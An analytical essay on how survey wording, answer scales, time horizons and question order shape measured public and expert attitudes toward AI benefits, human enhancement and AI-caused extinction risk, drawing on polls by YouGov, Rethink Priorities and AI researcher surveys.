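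Likelihood was almost unrelated to the overall rating, with a correlation of 0.05 across the 71 statements (on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship). People's forecasts of what AI will do are therefore poor evidence of whether they want it. Risk and benefit together accounted for about 96% of the differences in the overall rating, and benefit counted for more than risk. The overall rating summarizes the two well, but the separate ratings can't be recovered from it, because a score near zero could come from two high ratings or two low ones.

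However, people who saw more risk in AI tended to see less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64. Some of this correlation may come from how people filled in the questionnaire. Each respondent gave 75 ratings, including one that the researchers later dropped, and answered questions about themselves, in a median time of under ten minutes. At that speed, people may form one impression of a statement and mark every scale to match.

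*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared the same Germans with 119 academic AI experts. The experts' overall ratings were less negative, at −4 on average, and their ratings of risk and benefit were less closely linked, with a correlation of −0.30. Benefit counted about three times as much as risk in the experts' overall judgements, and about twice as much in the public's. So the two groups differ in how they weigh dangers as well as in how many they see, which a single scale from harm to good could not have shown. The comparison is rough because the experts answered in English and the public in German, and because the researchers recruited experts through their own contacts and lists of recent authors.

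### Whether positive and negative attitudes are opposites

If hope and worry were two ends of one line, a single scale would be enough. Krägeloh (2025) tested this with 96 statements about AI and 604 US adults, who said in January 2024 how far they agreed with each. The test used Rasch analysis, a method for checking whether a set of items can measure one thing. In its simplest form, for items that people either accept or reject, the model is

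$$P(\text{agree}) = \frac{e^{\theta - b}}{1 + e^{\theta - b}}$$

where $\theta$ is the person's attitude and $b$ is the difficulty of the item. Someone whose attitude equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of agreeing, and the chance rises the more favourable the person is. The assumption that matters is that each person has only one $\theta$. If people's answers to an item depart too far from the predictions, the item does not belong on the scale. Krägeloh used an extended version for five answer options.

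To place all the statements on a single scale, Krägeloh reversed the scores of the 54 negative ones, so that agreeing with a worry counted as an unfavourable attitude, and then repeatedly removed the worst-fitting items. After 82 deletions, the remaining 14 items fitted, but all of them were positive. A measure of attitudes that left out people's worries was of little use, so Krägeloh analysed the positive and negative statements separately. The resulting AI Attitudes Inventory has eight positive and eight negative items and gives each respondent two scores.

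The positive and negative attitude scores had a correlation of only −0.29, so each accounts for about 8% of the variation in the other. On a scale from 8 to 40, positive attitudes rose from an average of 20.5 among people with no more than a high school education to 26.1 among those with a postgraduate degree. Negative attitudes did not differ by education. If both had been measured on a single scale, people with postgraduate degrees would have looked more favourable, and readers might have concluded that they worried less.

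Krägeloh does not count the people who score high or low on both sides, but the correlation allows a rough estimate. If the two scores follow a joint bell curve, the share of people above the median on both is

$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{\arcsin r}{2\pi}$$

where $r$ is the correlation, and the share below the median on both is the same. For −0.29, this gives 20% who are more hopeful and more worried than the typical respondent, and another 20% who are less of each. With the German correlation of −0.64, the figure is 14% for each group. A single scale would therefore place between a quarter and two fifths of people somewhere near the middle for two opposite reasons.

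The two attitudes may be less separate than the correlation of −0.29 suggests. The positive and negative items aren't opposites. Most people could agree, without feeling torn, that AI has the potential to improve healthcare (a positive item) and that its possible use for cyber-attacks is concerning (a negative item). Some respondents also tend to agree with whatever they read, which raises both of their scores and pulls the correlation towards zero. This habit could help to explain why people who reported more depression, anxiety and stress scored slightly higher on both attitudes, although Krägeloh suggests that distress makes people more alert to both good and bad prospects.

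Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes Towards AI*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that acceptance and fear can be seen as two poles of the same spectrum. They wrote twelve statements, half positive and half negative, about people's thoughts, feelings and intended behaviour, and gave them to 490 US adults. One general attitude accounted for 79% of the variation that the statements had in common. The other 21% came from a factor that only the negative statements shared, which they treat as an effect of wording.

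The disagreement is partly about how to interpret similar data. In both studies, the negative items had something in common beyond a general dislike of AI. Krägeloh attributes this mainly to a second attitude, while Stein and colleagues attribute it to phrasing. Neither study can show which explanation is right, because nearly every worry is phrased negatively and nearly every hope positively. Researchers could separate the effects of attitude and phrasing by also writing hopes in negative form, such as "AI will not improve healthcare", and worries in positive form, such as "AI will keep my data safe".

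The choice of statements probably also matters. Stein and colleagues aimed for a one-dimensional measure of how people feel about AI in general, where liking and disliking tend to exclude each other. Krägeloh's final items are mostly about particular consequences, many of which can happen together. Krägeloh also cites an Indian study of attitudes to robots in which positive and negative scores tended slightly to rise together. Schepman and Rodway (2026), in *Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, consider public attitudes to AI ambivalent and think a general scale should capture this. On balance, two scores seem safer for questions about consequences, because pollsters can combine them later but can't split a single score.

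### Who benefits

A question about benefit should also make clear who is supposed to benefit. The World Risk Poll asks about "people in this country". Someone in a poor country who thinks AI will help humanity, but expects the profits to go abroad and the local call centre to close, would be right to answer "mostly harm". Our World in Data's *Views about AI's impact on society in the next 20 years* gives the question as "Will artificial intelligence help or harm people in the next 20 years?" This wording omits "mostly" and "in this country", so a reader would think respondents had judged AI's effect on people everywhere.

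The German questionnaire has a similar problem. Brauner and colleagues asked about risk "for yourself personally", but their question on usefulness did not specify for whom. The high average for risk and the low one for benefit may therefore refer to different people. They also asked about risk to society but dropped that rating, which had a correlation of 0.93 with personal risk. Respondents may think that whatever endangers society endangers them too, or they may have seen two similar scales and given the same answer twice.

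Latzer and colleagues asked Swiss internet users about "convergent technologies", their term for combinations of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. 21% agreed that these bring more advantages than disadvantages for society, and 17% agreed with a matching statement that they do so "for me personally". The gap was widest among people in their twenties, at 31% for society and 24% for themselves. The scale had five points, so the 79% who didn't agree about society will include people who chose the middle as well as people who see more disadvantages.

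The researchers found a wider gap for the internet, which 60% called beneficial for society, while 48% said their own use had more positive than negative effects on their lives. An unknown part of this 12-point gap comes from the wording, because the first statement requires only some benefit, while the second requires the good to outweigh the bad.

### If the technology existed

People who are asked whether AI "will" help have to judge both what AI will be able to do and whether that would be good. Someone may answer "neither" just because they think AI is overrated. With a conditional question, respondents don't have to make a forecast. Brauner and colleagues asked for the overall rating "assuming this development comes true", and Latzer and colleagues asked all respondents what impact AI applications superior to humans would have on humanity if they existed.

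Sixty percent of Swiss respondents expected a negative impact, including 66% of women and 55% of men. These figures are about the impact on humanity, so they are weak evidence of whether respondents expected to be worse off themselves. The published results have no "don't know" category, although 27% had chosen that answer when asked whether such AI would ever exist. Some of these people are probably among the 24% who answered "neutral", along with those who expected great good and great harm in equal measure.

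The question leaves open who would control the applications and what they would be for, and the word "superior" may suggest a rival more than a tool. Respondents could therefore be judging different futures, with some picturing a superhuman doctor and others a superhuman ruler. Comparing the Swiss 60% with the 43% of Europeans who expected mostly harm in the 2019 World Risk Poll does not show that the Swiss are unusually pessimistic, because the Swiss respondents were asked to assume that a far more powerful technology existed and to judge its effect on all of humanity.

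### What people count as enhancement

Questions about human enhancement have the same difficulties, and it is also hard to decide what counts as enhancement. Latzer and colleagues asked about "cyborg technologies", which they define as devices that people wear or have implanted to go beyond their biological limits. The definition excludes devices used for medical reasons, such as pacemakers. Their examples include headbands that record brain activity and are meant to improve concentration, and microchips under the skin that open doors.

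In the survey, 31% knew of such devices, and 26% of those said they used them, which comes to 8% of all internet users. The researchers then asked these users to describe their devices in their own words. Some named headband-like products that fit the definition, but others listed fitness watches and smart jewellery, which only record what the body does, or blood sugar and blood pressure monitors, which are medical. Nobody mentioned an implant. Latzer and colleagues conclude that the true share of users is below 8%.

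The open question is a cheap and effective check, and without it readers would probably have accepted the 8% figure. But only the roughly 87 people who said they used the devices were asked it. Others may also have been thinking of a fitness watch when they judged whether cyborg technologies make life more convenient (25% agreed) or lead to new forms of cybercrime (78% agreed). A short open question asking a random part of the whole sample which devices they had in mind would show how far the misunderstanding affects those answers.

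Latzer and colleagues write that one in ten internet users would use wearable or implantable products once they were available and affordable. But according to the caption of their chart, the percentage is based only on people who know of such devices and do not use them, about 250 of the 1,078 respondents. If the caption is right, the 10% is about 25 people, or 2% of the sample, and its margin of error is nearly four percentage points even if respondents were picked purely at random.

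### Several questions in one

"Wearable or implantable" also makes the item double-barrelled: it asks about two things but allows only one answer. Someone who would wear a headband but never accept a chip cannot answer accurately. The difference matters because when the Swiss survey reported the two separately in 2023, 11% used wearable devices and 3% used implanted ones.

The item on moral duty combines even more claims. It states that "society and individual citizens have a moral obligation to use convergent technologies" to optimise themselves and improve human welfare, and 14% agreed. This contains at least four claims, because it covers two parties and two purposes. A person could think that governments should use new technology to improve welfare but find it absurd that anyone should have to optimise themselves. Some people with this view will reject the whole statement and others will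 agree because they support half of it, so we can't tell whether 14% overstates or understates support for any one claim.

A survey item can fit a statistical model well and still be double-barrelled. One item kept after Krägeloh's long selection process asks whether people trust AI to make "fair and transparent decisions" that affect "me or others". An algorithm can be fair without being transparent, but the item will still fit the model if most respondents react to its general tone.

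Latzer and colleagues count agreement with the statement on duty as a sign of transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome human limits. They also count agreement with the statement that convergent technologies can significantly exceed the progress humanity has made through biological evolution, and 19% agreed with it. But this second statement is about what technology can do. People could agree with it even if the prospect horrified them, or be enthusiastic about the prospect but disagree because they think evolution is hard to beat. To find out whether people want this, pollsters would have to ask whether it would be good.

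### Freedom to enhance, or a ban

Of the Swiss respondents, 63% agreed that people should be completely free to decide how far they use convergent technologies to improve their abilities or well-being. Latzer and colleagues think this suggests a need for the freedom not to use them, since few people share transhumanist beliefs. That is plausible, but the item also covers the freedom to use the technologies, so supporters of enhancement have reason to agree too. A separate item for each freedom would show which of them people care about.

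The American AIMS survey seems to point the other way. According to Humanist Perspectives' *AI's Moment is Here. Let's Get it Right* (2023), 62% of US adults at least somewhat supported a global ban on the development of "AI-enhanced humans", and 64% supported one on "robot-human hybrids". The survey did not define either term. The article raises the question of whether someone with an AI-programmed hearing aid, an AI-powered pacemaker or a responsive artificial limb would count, and suggests that most respondents probably imagined something closer to a cyborg.

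The terms are also loaded. "Hybrids" sounds like something made in a laboratory, and a ban on developing enhanced humans makes people sound like manufactured products. Krägeloh's inventory includes a similar idea in much friendlier language, that AI can "augment and enhance human intelligence and creativity". Respondents who like that idea might well also support a ban on "AI-enhanced humans".

The AIMS figures may also reflect a general readiness to restrict AI. In the same survey, support for six other measures, including a six-month pause in development and a ban on machines with feelings, ranged from 56% to 69%. Support for the two enhancement bans fell in the middle of that range, which gives little sign that enhancement worried people more than other aspects of AI. Asking whether people support allowing or funding enhancement would help show how much of the 62% is about enhancement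 itself.

Swiss support for leaving enhancement to the individual and American support for forbidding it don't show that the two countries disagree, because the survey questions described different things. The Swiss read about people improving their own well-being, while the Americans read about the development of a new kind of human. The same person could support both the freedom and the ban if they pictured a hearing aid when answering the first question and an armoured soldier when answering the second. To compare the countries, pollsters would need to define enhancement with the same examples in both, and give each wording to a random half of each sample.

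## Asking whether AI could cause human extinction

Depending on the poll, between 4% and 73% of Americans seem to fear that AI will end humanity. Opinion changed between those polls, but much of the range comes from pollsters asking different questions. Some ask how likely people think extinction is. Others ask how concerned people are about it, whether preventing it should be a priority, or which of several causes is most likely. A few don't mention AI and count how many people name it themselves.

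### Five things an extinction item can measure

The most direct questions ask for a likelihood. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction", or an outcome about as bad, and 47% answered 10% or more. In June 2023 Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 US adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 15%, though the most common answer was around 1%. Pollsters can also offer words instead of numbers. In April 2023, 9% of 2,444 US adults thought it at least "moderately likely" that AI would cause extinction within ten years (Elsey and Moss, 2023, *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*).

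YouGov asks US adults to rate their concern that AI could bring about "the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, 19% of 20,810 adults were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Rethink Priorities points out that respondents may be using "concerned" to report how probable they think the event is, how terrible it would be, or how anxious they feel.

Elsey and Moss measured anxiety separately in their April poll by asking how much people worry in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI, and 72% answered only a little or not at all. The other 28% include people who worry about their jobs or fake videos, so the share who regularly worry about extinction is probably lower. Many of the 46% in YouGov's poll were therefore judging the risk more than reporting that they felt anxious.

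Other items ask whether the risk should be a priority. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US research organisation, published a one-sentence statement, signed by prominent AI researchers and executives, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. In its June poll, Rethink Priorities found that 59% of US adults agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. When asked whether they supported or opposed it, 58% supported it. The two results are almost the same, but the same people answered both questions and may have wanted to be consistent, which weakens the evidence that the choice of wording made little difference.

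In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 US adult citizens which of eleven causes, "if any", they thought were "the most likely to cause human extinction". Respondents could choose up to three, and 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 16% robots or AI. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities had used a shorter list and allowed only one choice. In that survey, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI, the lowest share for any of the five specific causes.

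Researchers can find out whether people think of AI unprompted only if the question doesn't mention it. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to "list three things" they considered "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years". After weighting, 9% named AI, 58% climate change, 42% nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and 37% pandemics.

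Researchers have to sort such answers into categories, and the categories they choose affect the ranking. Climate change came first when Elsey and Moss counted weapons of mass destruction separately from other wars. When they combined the two, war came first at 75%, while all environmental causes combined came to 65%.

### How these answers fit together

One person can consistently give all of these answers, even those that seem to conflict. In the same month, for example, 46% of Americans in one poll were concerned about AI ending the human race, and only 4% in another named AI as the most likely cause of extinction. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction this century at 10% from nuclear war and 3% from AI. This person would name nuclear war as the most likely cause and call extinction from AI within ten years unlikely. A 3% chance of everyone dying is still a good reason to be concerned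 and to want governments to act. If a question didn't mention AI, the same person might list nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic.

A ranking also may not reflect a change in opinion. If everyone came to think extinction from AI was twice as likely as they had thought before, but still less likely than extinction from nuclear war, the share naming AI as the most likely cause would not change.

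Answers about likelihood and concern can differ even within one poll. Later in April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 US adult citizens about nine possible causes of extinction. AI came fifth for concern, with 46% at least somewhat concerned, but seventh for likelihood, with 44% calling it at least somewhat likely. The gap was much larger, and in the other direction, for an act of God, which 62% thought at least somewhat likely to end humanity but only 42% were concerned about. Some believers may expect God to end the world without fearing it.

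The choice of question can reverse a comparison between groups. In August 2025, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI from YouGov's list of causes, so Republicans looked more worried. In September 2026, when people were asked how concerned they were about AI ending humanity, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned. Opinion may have changed in the 13 months between the polls, and not all Democrats are liberals. But Democrats also used more of their three choices in the 2025 poll on other causes, which left fewer for AI. Climate change was chosen by 56% of Democrats and 12% of Republicans, and a pandemic by 35% and 19%.

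The same thing may have happened in Britain. Elsey and Moss were surprised that voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to name AI, although the party's manifesto had not raised the subject. They suggest that these voters may have had a choice left over because fewer of them listed climate change. Asking people to rate every cause separately would avoid this problem, because rating one cause highly would not stop them from rating another highly too.

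### Trends in concern and awareness

YouGov has repeated its US concern item for more than three years. The share concerned was 46% in April 2023 and 43% that November. According to YouGov (2025), it was 37% in March 2025 and 43% again in June. The six-point rise in three months is only a little more than chance could produce if both polls had about 1,100 respondents, as the June one did. The apparent trend also depends on the starting point, since a chart that began in March 2025 would miss the earlier fall.

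The change since 2023 differs greatly by ideology. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. A 19-point rise is too large to put down to chance, even if a national poll includes only a few hundred liberals. Liberals may now think extinction is more likely, or they may have become more hostile to AI and the companies that make it, and "concerned" could express either. Asking about both likelihood and concern in the same repeated surveys would help to separate these explanations.

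The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation interested in public awareness of such risks, has instead tracked how many Americans mention AI unprompted. It asks them to list "three events, in order of probability" that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". It counts people as aware of the risk from AI if they mention AI, robots or computers, but not if they only write "technology". The share counted as aware was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in its latest survey.

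With 300 respondents per survey, the rise from 12% to 15% could easily be chance. The rise from 15% to 24% is larger than the roughly six points that chance would usually explain. The respondents came from Prolific, an opt-in panel, and may follow technology news more closely than other Americans. That would make the percentages too high without necessarily affecting the trend. The Observatory calls the method rough, says that some participants did not take all the questions seriously, and does not consider the 24% very meaningful on its own.

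Critics of the series object that someone can know about the risk and still think three other causes are more likely, and that a place in the top three may mean a 20% chance to one person and a one-in-a-million chance to another. Both objections are right about the share who name AI in any one survey. They also limit what the trend can show, since that share could rise just because people stopped worrying about pandemics. Unprompted answers still have a clear advantage over the concern item, because respondents can't be reacting to a mention of AI in the question.

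In Britain, the share of people who chose AI from a list of threats to human survival rose by 10 points in 2023, after six years of tracking (YouGov, 2023). Elsey and Moss give the 2023 figure as 17%, so it must have been about 7% before. That year, people could react to both ChatGPT, released the year before, and the public warning in the new CAIS statement.

### What counts as the end of humanity

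Pollsters also describe the outcome in different ways. A question about "the death of all humans" is strict, because it excludes every outcome with survivors. Quinnipiac University used a looser phrase in September 2026, when it found that 73% of US adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could "potentially threaten human survival". Someone could be concerned in this sense and still be confident that people would defeat a dangerous AI. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covers a US poll from the same month that used another phrase. YouGov asked Britons that month whether AI "ending all human life" was a realistic or unrealistic prospect.

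| Phrase | Who used it | Outcome with survivors that respondents might count |
|---|---|---|
| "ending all human life" | YouGov, Britain | None |
| "the end of the human race on Earth" | YouGov, US | People live on other planets, or have changed so much that they no longer seem human |
| "destroy humanity" | US poll in The Express Tribune | Civilisation collapses |
| "threaten human survival" | Quinnipiac University, US | People overcome the threat |
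| "permanent and severe disempowerment" | Grace and colleagues, AI researchers | People live on but no longer control their future |

How much these differences matter is mostly unknown, because none of these polls compared two of the phrases by giving them to random halves of one sample. An experiment in July 2018 made this comparison for a smaller difference in wording, partly because earlier surveys had used different verbs and found different results. Some of its 395 US participants estimated the chance that humans would "go extinct" within 50, 100 and 500 years, and the others estimated the chance that humans would "be wiped out". The two groups' answers did not differ significantly.

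That is reassuring, but the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Estimates for 100 years averaged 16%, with a standard deviation of 23 points. If the two groups were about equal in size, the margin of error for the difference between their averages was around 4.5 points, more than a quarter of the average. The questions also asked about extinction from any cause, and the verbs might matter more when the cause is AI. "Be wiped out" suggests that someone is responsible, and people may find it easier to imagine a machine in that role than an asteroid.

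The question is also ambiguous about who would be responsible. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. If a terrorist used AI to design a virus that killed everyone, some respondents would say that AI had caused the extinction, and others would blame the terrorist or the virus. In an open question, a person who feared this might write "pandemic" and not be counted as worried about AI.

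### Ten years or five hundred

The time limit in the question has a large effect on answers. In Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll, the share who thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely rose from 9% for the next 10 years to 22% for the next 50. A YouGov poll that month set no time limit, and 44% thought extinction was at least somewhat likely. Some of that gap probably comes from the answer options, since "somewhat likely" may suggest a lower probability than "moderately likely", but respondents given no limit could also have been thinking of the very distant future.

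For AI, a longer period allows more time for the technology to be invented as well as to do harm. Someone who thinks that dangerous AI is 30 years away should put the risk over the next 10 years near zero, even if they expect disaster afterwards. A question about a short period therefore partly measures when people expect powerful AI, and a low answer does not show that they think such AI would be safe.

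People do not seem to scale their answers to the length of the period in any exact way. In the 2018 experiment, the median chance of extinction from any cause was 1% for 50 years, 5% for 100 years and 20% for 500 years. If the risk stayed constant, the chance over $T$ years would follow from the chance over 50 years, $p_{50}$:

$$p_T = 1 - (1 - p_{50})^{T/50}$$

If the risk of extinction were constant over time, a 1% risk over 50 years would mean about 2% over 100 years and 10% over 500. The participants' medians for these two longer periods were at least twice as high. Taken literally, they imply that the second half-century is about four times as dangerous as the first, and that later half-centuries are on average safer than the second.

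Someone could believe this, for instance if they expect dangerous technologies to arrive late this century and people then to learn to control them. But many participants probably chose a larger round number for a longer period. Each participant answered for all three periods, which may have prompted them to give different numbers. If a separate group had answered for each period, the medians might have been closer together. Similarly, in YouGov's second April 2023 poll, 18% of respondents thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within the next decade and 51% within the next millennium. The second share was less than three times the first, though the period was 100 times as long.

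For these reasons, it would be a mistake to convert an answer about the next 10 years into one about the next 50, or to compare polls with different time horizons by adjusting only for the number of years. Even when a question uses a fixed date such as 2100, the horizon gets shorter each time the poll is repeated.

### What AI researchers answered

Grace and colleagues used four versions of the question in their 2023 survey of AI researchers. They asked all participants to divide 100% among five possible outcomes for the long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They also gave each participant one of three more direct questions, all of which combined extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

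| What the researchers judged | Share giving at least a 10% chance |
|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run impact, assuming that high-level machine intelligence exists | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI within 100 years | 41% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI, with no time limit | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment because humans cannot control AI | 51% |

Between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. At one point, Grace and colleagues instead describe the results of the three direct questions as the shares who gave *more than* a 10% chance. Because 10% is a popular round number, leaving out everyone who chose exactly 10% could lower the shares considerably.

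The question about losing control should not have produced the highest figure. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. The earlier survey, in 2022, showed the same pattern more clearly, with a median of 10% for loss of control and 5% for AI in general.

The doubling may mean very little. The two questions were answered by different groups, of only 162 and 149 people. Most people choose round numbers, so few answers fall between 5% and 10%, and the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as slightly more than half of the participants answer 10% or more. In 2023, when the groups were much larger, 51% answered 10% or more for loss of control and 47% for AI in general, and that four-point gap could still be due to chance.

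Describing a cause may also have a real effect on answers. In its second April 2023 poll, YouGov first asked about the end of the human race without naming a cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later in the questionnaire, 66% of the same respondents were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event to be more likely than a general one that includes it. That explanation fits judgments of probability better than concern, since people can be calm about extinction in the abstract and still dread nuclear war. But in both surveys, a concrete cause may have made the event easier to imagine.

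When a question combines extinction with disempowerment, the answers also don't show how many researchers are worried about each. A researcher who gives 1% to extinction and 9% to a future in which people survive without power should answer 10%, and so should one who gives 10% to extinction and nothing to disempowerment. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that many headlines nevertheless gave a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

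Grace and colleagues note that answers about "extremely bad" outcomes were close to answers about extinction or disempowerment, which suggests that participants were mostly picturing one of these two rather than a lesser disaster. Researchers would need to ask about each separately to find out which. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 project by Karger and colleagues in which AI experts gave a median of 3% for extinction alone by 2100. That is lower than the medians of 5% and 10% for the combined outcome, but the participants and the time limit were also different.

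### Whether the question puts the idea in people's heads

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the researcher survey after reading the questions. Dietterich told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that asking in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. For some questions, participants also had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it because the questions about extinction did not specify how it would happen. Katja Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider the risk a concern, and that there should be at least one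 survey about it.

The survey's results weaken part of this criticism. The question that asked participants to assume high-level machine intelligence produced the lowest share of the four, so the assumption does not seem to have raised the figures much. That question also listed good outcomes, and 38% of researchers still gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 10%. However, its example of an extremely bad outcome was human extinction, so it also introduced that idea to participants.

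By late 2023, almost all AI researchers must have heard the idea that AI could cause human extinction. For them, the main objection is that the question makes extinction look like a standard research topic and asks for a number from people who would never have calculated one. Dietterich doubts that most participants analyzed the risk carefully, and the mismatch between their answers about extinction from loss of control and about extinction in general supports this.

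Dietterich's refusal also raises the question of who answered. Only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted in 2023 took part. The team paid participants and revealed little about the content in advance, so that people with strong views would not be more likely to respond. About 10% of participants had thought extensively about the social impact of smarter-than-human AI, which suggests that committed campaigners did not dominate the sample. But participants who had thought more about AI risks rated extremely bad outcomes as more likely, so the results would have been higher if this group was even modestly overrepresented.

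Members of the public are more likely to meet the idea for the first time in the questionnaire. Open questions test for this directly. In Britain, 9% named AI without a prompt in 2024, while 17% chose it from YouGov's list in 2023. The effect of the list is probably larger than this gap suggests, because YouGov respondents chose only about two answers on average, while most people in the open survey gave three. Giving fewer answers should have lowered every percentage in YouGov's poll, and climate change was indeed lower there, at 38% compared with 58% in the open survey.

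Elsey and Moss offer two explanations for the increase. People may not think of AI on their own but find it plausible once they see it listed. Or they may think of it but not write it down for fear of looking silly, and feel comfortable choosing it from a list. Only the first explanation supports the objection, because under the second, the open question undercounts people who already hold the belief.

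Another Rethink Priorities poll, from April 2023, is relevant to the second explanation. It asked Americans what share of the population thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, compared with the 9% who said they thought so themselves. People who hide an unpopular opinion may be more honest about what others think, so the true share could be above 9%. Respondents may also overestimate how worried others are, as the researchers acknowledge.

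YouGov tested whether earlier questions had influenced answers to its question about concern that AI could end the human race. In the first April 2023 poll, respondents had already answered a question about AI overtaking human intelligence and one about a pause in AI development, which mentioned fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". After criticism, YouGov ran a second poll that dropped the intelligence question and asked about the pause after the extinction questions. The second poll also asked about extinction in general first, added eight other possible causes, and asked about concern only if respondents did not think it impossible for AI to end the human race. In both polls, 46% were concerned, counting the 10% who chose "impossible" in the second poll as not concerned.

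This is good evidence that the 46% did not depend on the alarming question about the pause, but it is not a true experiment on question order. YouGov changed several things at once, and their effects could have cancelled out. For instance, removing the mention of profound risks may have lowered concern while a series of questions about the end of the human race raised it. The second poll included a randomised test of alarming wording, though on a different question. Support for a six-month pause was 57% when the question gave no arguments and 61% when it mentioned the technology leaders' letter and their fears. With about a third of the 1,000 respondents in each group, a four-point difference could easily be chance.

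For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities asked a new sample whether they agreed with the statement and why. About 31% disagreed. Of these, 36% said other priorities were more important, 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 21.6% thought AI was not a threat yet. Smaller groups said people would stay in control of AI (8.8%) or pointed to its benefits (8.8%). One respondent wrote "It's not nuclear war bad", and another doubted the danger because Siri, Apple's voice assistant, could not even take down text messages reliably.

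Only about 7% of the whole sample disagreed and wrote that AI would not cause extinction. The true share who believe this is probably higher, because people wrote down only the reasons that came to mind, but much of the disagreement was clearly about the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. Without that comparison, some of those who disagreed might have agreed. The 26% who had disagreed in the June poll therefore did not all dismiss the risk.

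These explanations also show that many of those who disagreed had understood the statement and had a reason to reject it. They provide much less evidence about the people who agreed, whom the objection mainly concerns. The researchers did not formally analyse the comments from this group, but found that many just repeated that AI was a risk. Either someone with a settled fear of AI or someone who had first considered the idea a minute earlier might write that. Asking respondents how AI might cause extinction, or whether they had thought about it before the survey, would help to tell these people apart.

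## How the answer scale changes the answer

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, estimated the chance of various catastrophes. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives 1% for the superforecasters and 6% for the experts. For extinction caused by AI, the graduates' median was 2%.

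The institute then asked the same people a different version of the questions. It first showed them ten examples of events and their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". This time the median was 1 in 15 million for human extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

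### 5% or 1 in 15 million

The first answer is 750,000 times the second. For AI, the ratio is 600,000. In a world of eight billion people, a 2% risk of extinction from AI means 160 million expected deaths, while a risk of 1 in 30 million means about 270. A government could justify many more safety measures with the first figure than with the second.

The answer scale had less effect on the relative size of the risks than on their absolute size. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes when people gave percentages, and 50% when they gave odds. A ratio of medians is only a rough guide to what individuals think, but these ratios suggest that people's views of AI's share of the risk are more stable than their views of the total risk.

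The institute also asked the graduates when humanity would die out, and the median answer was the year 2500. If the risk were the same every year, that would imply about an 11% chance by 2100, which is much closer to the answers given as percentages than to those given as odds. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) found a similar inconsistency in AI researchers' timelines by asking for either a year or a probability.

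It is tempting to conclude that odds produce low answers and percentages high ones, but the follow-up changed two things at once. Respondents had to answer as odds, and they had also just read a list that included very rare events. They may even have taken the list as a hint that their earlier answers were too high, since everyone had already answered in percentages. To separate these effects, researchers would need to randomly assign each person to one combination of format and examples:

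| | No examples | Examples of common events | Examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Percentage** | Median 5% in the 2022 survey | Not asked | Not asked |
| **1-in-X odds** | Not asked | Not asked | Median 1 in 15 million in the 2022 survey |

Comparing cells within a row would show the effect of the examples, and comparing them within a column would show the effect of the format. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement proposed much the same experiment in the comments. One suggested showing some people the rare examples as percentages, such as a 0.0003% risk of dying from lightning, and showing others odds with common examples, such as a 1 in 6 chance of a die landing on five.

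*Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (Persoskie and Downs, 2015) is the closest study to this experiment, though it predates the tournament and covers ordinary hazards. Participants estimated unlikely risks on different numeric scales, such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000", and some saw other risks for comparison. The scale strongly affected the estimates. Seeing other risks did not weaken this effect, but it did reduce gross overestimates of rare events. The format and the examples therefore probably both lowered the tournament survey's answers, though these results cannot show how much each contributed.

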